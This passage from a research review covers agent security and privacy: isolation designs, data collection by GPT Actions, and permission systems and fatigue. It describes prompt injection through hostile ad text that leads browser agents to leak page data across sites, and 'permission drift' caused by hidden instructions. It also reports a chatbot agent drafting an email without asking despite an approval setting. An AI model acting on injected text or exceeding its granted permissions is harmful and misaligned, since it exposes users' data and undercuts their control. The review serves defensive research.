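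ACE also checks where data will go before it runs the plan. In one version, each piece of data has a set of labels, L, and each app has a set of labels it may receive, C. The app can receive the data only if L ⊆ C, meaning every label on the data is also in the app's set. For example, bank details labelled {financial} cannot go to an email app cleared only for {personal}. If the plan combines two pieces of data, the result carries the labels of both.

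No attacker's app ran under ACE in the 1,054 original InjecAgent cases. This protection seems to come with some loss of flexibility. On the benchmark where apps had to work together, ACE got 81% of the final answers right with GPT-4o and 86% with GPT-4.1, compared with IsolateGPT's 95% with the older GPT-4. This is only a rough comparison because the models and set-ups differed. ACE also handles one request at a time and depends on the user to specify how sensitive a request is. Planning in advance would probably work badly for a request such as "deal with anything urgent in my inbox", because the right steps depend on the contents of the emails.

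Other designs also keep untrusted text away from the part that plans. *AgentSys* (2026) describes one called CaMeL, in which a model that cannot use tools reads the untrusted content, and only structured summaries that pass a policy check go back to the planner.

In WashU's *Traditional computer security principles can help develop secure agentic systems*, Iqbal described IsolateGPT as a way to understand the "viability, strengths and limitations" of isolation, not as a finished defence. ACE's results show one such limitation, which is that the part connecting the apps also needs protection, but they don't undermine the case for separating apps.

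### Agents that reconnect websites

The same problem has now appeared in browsers, where the idea of isolation came from. Agentic browsers include an LLM that can read pages and, in some cases, click and type for the user. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested whether the agents in seven of these browsers respected the boundaries between sites.

A web page often contains frames that display material from other sites, such as advertisements. The browser keeps each frame separate from the surrounding page, but an agent asked to summarise the page may read both. If hostile text in an advertisement causes the agent to copy the rest of the page into a form, the agent bypasses the browser's same-origin policy and gives the advertiser data that the policy would normally protect.

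The researchers demonstrated this kind of theft in the Agent Mode of ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also gave their agents the necessary access, but the researchers found no prompt injection that worked on them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that the same-origin policy in these browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

The study does not establish how strong that resistance is. In their test, the researchers asked the agents to follow a page's instructions, and only Atlas's Agent Mode readily complied. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That is a reasonable objection to treating the result as a ready-made attack, but the design still matters because an agent with less access would do less damage whenever an injection succeeded.

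Some browsers already limited access much more. Firefox's agent received only the text of the main page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. This is safer but much less useful. In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that people avoid agentic browsers for now. On the project's website, which they updated in April 2026, they advised users to proceed with caution.

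One problem they identified does not require prompt injection. Several agents keep a single chat history across different sites, so a false phone number from a fake bank page could later appear in an answer about the real bank. IsolateGPT's hub also keeps a memory of the user's dealings with all the apps, and running the apps in separate processes would not by itself prevent a similar mix-up there.

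Roesner and Kohlbrenner want browser makers to use a separate agent for each site, track where information came from, and limit its movement between sites. The separate agents closely resemble IsolateGPT's spokes. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), the security company Trail of Bits had likewise recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents.

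Google has taken a step in this direction with "Origin Sets", which apply the ideas behind the same-origin policy and Site Isolation to Chrome's agent. According to Google's *Chrome Security*, they aim to restrict the agent to sites related to its task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether a malicious page could influence the decision. In Google's own example, an agent collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another, so the agent must still be able to move between some sites.

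## What apps collect and who decides what they may see

Isolation can keep an app away from another app's data, but the app can still request plenty of data itself. To find out how much data GPTs requested, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024), with Iqbal as senior author, collected about 119,000 GPTs in May 2024 for *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*. They relied mainly on unofficial directories because OpenAI offered no way to download its store.

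Only 4.6% of the GPTs had an Action, the part that sends data to an outside service. The researchers found 4,592 different Actions, and about 83% of them came from someone other than the GPT's developer, judging by their web domains.

As with plugins, developers describe the data an Action accepts in ordinary language, and they word the same thing in many ways. One description was "city, state (Required)" and another, written in French, was for the name of a municipality. The researchers had to sort 40,261 such descriptions.

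The researchers first sorted 1,000 of the descriptions by hand, using and extending Android's list of data types. GPT-4o then sorted the rest. For each description, the researchers' software added the five most similar hand-sorted examples to the prompt. GPT-4o answered "other" when no type fitted, which happened for 35% of the descriptions. The researchers added new types until only 8% were left as "other". The final list had 145 data types in 24 categories.

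Three reviewers checked 2,013 of the labels and judged 91.5% of the data types correct. Many of the errors involved empty descriptions or descriptions that covered two kinds of data. The labels are accurate enough to show the main trends, but less reliable for rare types such as passwords.

### What the Actions asked for

Half of the Actions accepted five or more data items, and a fifth accepted at least ten. Among GPTs with Actions, 46.5% had one that collected search queries, 25.6% web addresses and 6.5% email addresses. Actions from third parties collected only about 6% more items on average than those from the GPT's own developer.

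OpenAI prohibited Actions from collecting passwords and API keys, the secret codes that programs use to log in to a service. Wu and colleagues report that 9.1% of GPTs with Actions, or about 0.4% of all the GPTs in the study, had Actions that collected these credentials. Most of these Actions collected API keys, and only 0.7% of GPTs with Actions had one that collected passwords. One of these GPTs, a task manager called Cax TaskPal, asked for a username and password and said it needed them for OAuth, which normally makes sharing a password unnecessary.

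Like the plugin counts, these figures show what data an Action can receive, not whether ChatGPT ever sent it or the developer misused it. The method can also miss some data collection, because a field labelled as a search query may contain almost anything the user typed.

The researchers saw this when they tried Healthy Chef, a recipe GPT with two Actions. The one that found recipes received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. The other, an advertising service called Adzedek, received the whole request, including health details.

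### Actions that share a GPT

Healthy Chef also shows how details meant for one service can end up in a request to another, because the Actions in a GPT share a context window, as plugins did. About 9% of GPTs with Actions had more than one, and just over half of those connected to different services.

An Action can also appear in many GPTs. The web page reader WebPilot was in 6% of the GPTs with Actions, and it appeared alongside 63 other Actions. The advertising service AdIntelli was in 3.5%, or roughly 190 GPTs. It received the GPT's name, the GPT's description, and keywords from the conversation. Wu and colleagues warn that AdIntelli could track people from one GPT to another, much as advertisers follow them between websites. But none of the three data types it declared identifies the user, so it would have needed another way to recognise the same person.

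Some of the collection was probably accidental. Nearly 2% of GPTs with Actions included OpenAI Profile, an example from OpenAI's page for creating GPTs. It served no purpose inside ChatGPT, and the researchers suspect that inexperienced developers left it in.

### What the privacy policies disclosed

OpenAI required every Action to link to a privacy policy. The researchers could download 94% of these policies, but many were useless. Of the policies that appeared at least four times, a third belonged to other services, such as GitHub or Google, 27% were empty, and 3.8% were a single-pixel image of the kind websites use to track visitors.

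An LLM picked out each policy's sentences about data collection and checked them against the data types the Action accepted. For most types, the policy mentioned nothing relevant. Only 5.8% of Actions disclosed everything they collected. The paper's abstract calls these disclosures clear, but the 5.8% seems to include vague ones, since one of the Actions listed had 20 vague disclosures and no clear ones.

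In a check of 113 Actions, the LLM found nearly all the real gaps in the policies, but about 13% of the gaps it reported were false alarms. A single false alarm stops an Action from counting as fully disclosed, so the true share of fully disclosed Actions is probably above 5.8%.

Other researchers have found similar problems. Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, studied 5,286 GPTs and judged 15% of the privacy policies complete. About 35% of the data fields they examined could carry sensitive or identifying information. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) reported that 29% of Actions collected too much sensitive data, and that most of these came from lesser-known services.

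ChatGPT's interface did not list the Actions inside a GPT, so users could not easily tell whose policies to read, and even a perfect policy would have helped only those who knew to look for it.

### Why ordinary permissions don't suit agents

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner recommended phone-style permissions for plugins in 2023. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues, including Iqbal, Roesner, Kohno and Zhang, argue that agents need permissions too, but that neither of the usual kinds works well for them.

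Suppose a user wants an agent to book flights. With install-time permissions, the user adds the travel tool and decides what it may see before anyone knows what the trips will require. If the user grants access to a passport number, the tool can also get it for domestic flights that don't require it. If the user refuses, an international booking may fail.

With run-time permissions, the agent asks for data when it needs it. To book a flight, it may have to ask for the user's name, date of birth, home city, passport number and payment card, and responding to these requests could take as long as filling in the airline's form. IsolateGPT's consent dialogs have the same drawback. People who see too many prompts also start approving them with little thought, which researchers call permission fatigue.

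Wu and colleagues therefore propose a permission assistant that would learn from a user's past decisions and make some later ones automatically. They first ran a user study to see whether people's choices were predictable enough.

### The study of 205 people

The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. The scenarios covered eight areas of life, including travel, finance, health and entertainment. After some practice at choosing the tools and data for a task, each participant answered 20 permission questions. For each piece of data, they could always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task did not need.

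Participants often shared unnecessary data. Only 3% never did, and 90% did so in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. Participants also withheld data that a tool needed, and only 8.9% never did. No participant's choices matched the researchers' view of what was necessary every time.

Withholding data is not always a mistake, though. Participants withheld their Social Security number in 46.3% of cases, and many who did had named finance as a privacy concern. They may well have preferred to do without the service rather than share the number.

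Context made a large difference. On average, participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment but only 22.2% in finance. Even within travel, the rate was 43.9% for requests involving a calendar and 17.8% for those involving a cloud drive, where the assistant would be looking for documents such as passport scans.

Participants became more cautious when the agent asked for unnecessary data. The share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 78.8%, while the share who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%. Some of that fall may have occurred because only a quarter of the questions contained mistakes, which gave participants fewer chances to choose each answer. The share who chose "never share" rose despite this.

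But people had to notice the mistake first. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time even when they recognized that it wasn't.

### How the predictor works

The predictor combines collaborative filtering with in-context learning. Collaborative filtering learns from similar users, as when a shop recommends a book because people with similar tastes bought it. In-context learning gives an LLM examples in its prompt so that it can follow their pattern without further training.

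1. The system takes the user's past "always share" and "never share" decisions. It records the request, the tool and the type of data for each one.
2. A collaborative filtering model places users and permission requests in a graph, linking each user to the requests they have answered. From these links, it learns a list of numbers for every user, u, and every request, r. The score u · r, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, indicates how likely the user is to agree.
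3. The system keeps only the predictions in which this model is most confident, which cover 35% of requests.
4. An LLM, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the user's past decisions and the retained predictions as examples. The prompt also includes the user's age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy.
5. The LLM predicts whether the user would share the data and gives a confidence score. If the score is low, the agent can ask the user instead.

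The researchers tested the predictor on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, using questions kept out of the training data. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 92.8% of the time when it predicted that a user would share something (its precision). Either method alone achieved most of this accuracy, and the LLM without collaborative filtering reached 84.4%.

The predictor was 66.9% accurate without any of the user's past decisions. Always predicting "share" would have been slightly more accurate, at 69.3%, but would have released everything that people wanted to keep private. Including the user's decisions from one to four past queries raised the predictor's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

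### Errors in a hundred decisions

A wrong refusal is inconvenient, but a wrong approval releases data the user wanted to protect, and nobody can reliably get it back. The table applies the study's error rates and its mix of answers to 100 decisions.

| What the user wants | Predictor shares | Predictor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Share (69 decisions) | 59 | 10 |
| Refuse (31 decisions) | 5 | 26 |

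The assistant would therefore release data against the user's wishes in about five of every hundred decisions. An agent that needs several pieces of data for each task could reach a hundred decisions quickly.

The researchers could raise accuracy to 94.4% by accepting only high-confidence predictions, but these covered 25.9% of the decisions. Out of a hundred decisions, the assistant would make about 26, with one or two errors of either kind, and would still have to prompt the user for the other 74.

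The flight booking would be a particularly hard case for the predictor, which was right about payment details only 59.1% of the time, mainly because it refused 87.5% of the requests that users would have approved. It did much better on easy cases, with no errors on hobbies or fitness goals. Results also varied between people. For 37.2% of users, it never shared anything wrongly, but its accuracy was only 49% for one user who shared freely in some areas and refused in others.

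### How far to trust the predictions

The participants were not sharing real passports or bank details. To make them think carefully, the researchers asked them about privacy beforehand and warned that the agent might request too much. This could have made them more cautious than usual, or they might have been careless because nothing was at stake. Finding out would require a study of people using their own data.

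The test also left out every answer in which a participant wanted the assistant to ask again next time. Across the study, "always" and "never" made up only about 45% of the answers about necessary data. The test therefore covered only cases in which people had already made up their minds, and the others would probably be harder to predict.

Accuracy here means agreement with the user, which doesn't always protect the user. If someone tends to share too much, a more accurate assistant will copy that habit more closely. The researchers also seem to have tested the predictor only on data that the task required, so the results don't show how well it would block a tool that requests more data than it needs.

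An attacker could also try to influence the predictions. A commentator in Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* warned of "permission drift", in which instructions hidden in a document gradually change what data an agent treats as necessary. Wu and colleagues partly address this kind of concern. They would keep the assistant outside the agent's LLM, and collaborative filtering uses fixed data labels, so clever wording should not affect the filtering once the system has labelled a request correctly.

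They left enforcement to other work, including IsolateGPT. Correctly predicting that the user would refuse to share a passport number is useless if the travel tool can read it from a shared context window. The IsolateGPT team likewise considers isolation necessary for reliable permissions.

### What other systems do

Permission systems for agents still rarely combine low user effort with reliable enforcement. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. They checked each for low user effort, rules with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement, meaning the system applies a rule the same way every time. None fully achieved all three. The permission predictor was among those that reduced effort, while IsolateGPT enforced decisions reliably but relied on asking the user. Only six proposals clearly let people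 change or withdraw a permission later.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These tended either to ask the user constantly or to let an LLM decide, with little explanation. Anthropic's Claude chatbot sometimes let the LLM decide while appearing to ask the user. With the setting on "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and the user could stop this only by removing access to the tool.

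Anthropic has since moved further towards automatic decisions. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions that each included one clearly dangerous command among the prompts. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped it 89% of the time. The testers stopped about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

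This is strong evidence of permission fatigue, even though Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. It is weaker evidence for automating decisions about personal data. Almost everyone would want to stop a command that destroys their work, so an automated reviewer can block such a command without knowing anything about the user. But people disagree about who should see their employment details.

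Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people are better protected when they write rules for an agent in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action, some had an automated reviewer, and some set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

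The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than approving each action did. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they often said yes, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. This fits the many "ask me next time" answers in the earlier permission study. People seem reluctant to decide in advance, even if they don't judge well in the moment.

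In Yan's short session, people who approved each action did slightly better than the automated reviewer, the reverse of Anthropic's result. Session length may explain part of the difference, since 18 prompts are much less tiring than 50. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also reported that time, fatigue, the risk of the task and their trust in the agent affected how closely they watched it.

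The best arrangement may therefore depend on the task. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), including Roesner and Kohno, built a system for comparing ways of involving the user. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from AI could reduce the mental effort, but no design was best in every case. Simulated users make tests easy to repeat, but they can only show the effects of the fatigue that researchers build into them.

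One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan notes that in the Janus tests, a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one. A traveller who lets an agent send a passport number for a flight to Tokyo may not want it to do the same for a flight to Denver.
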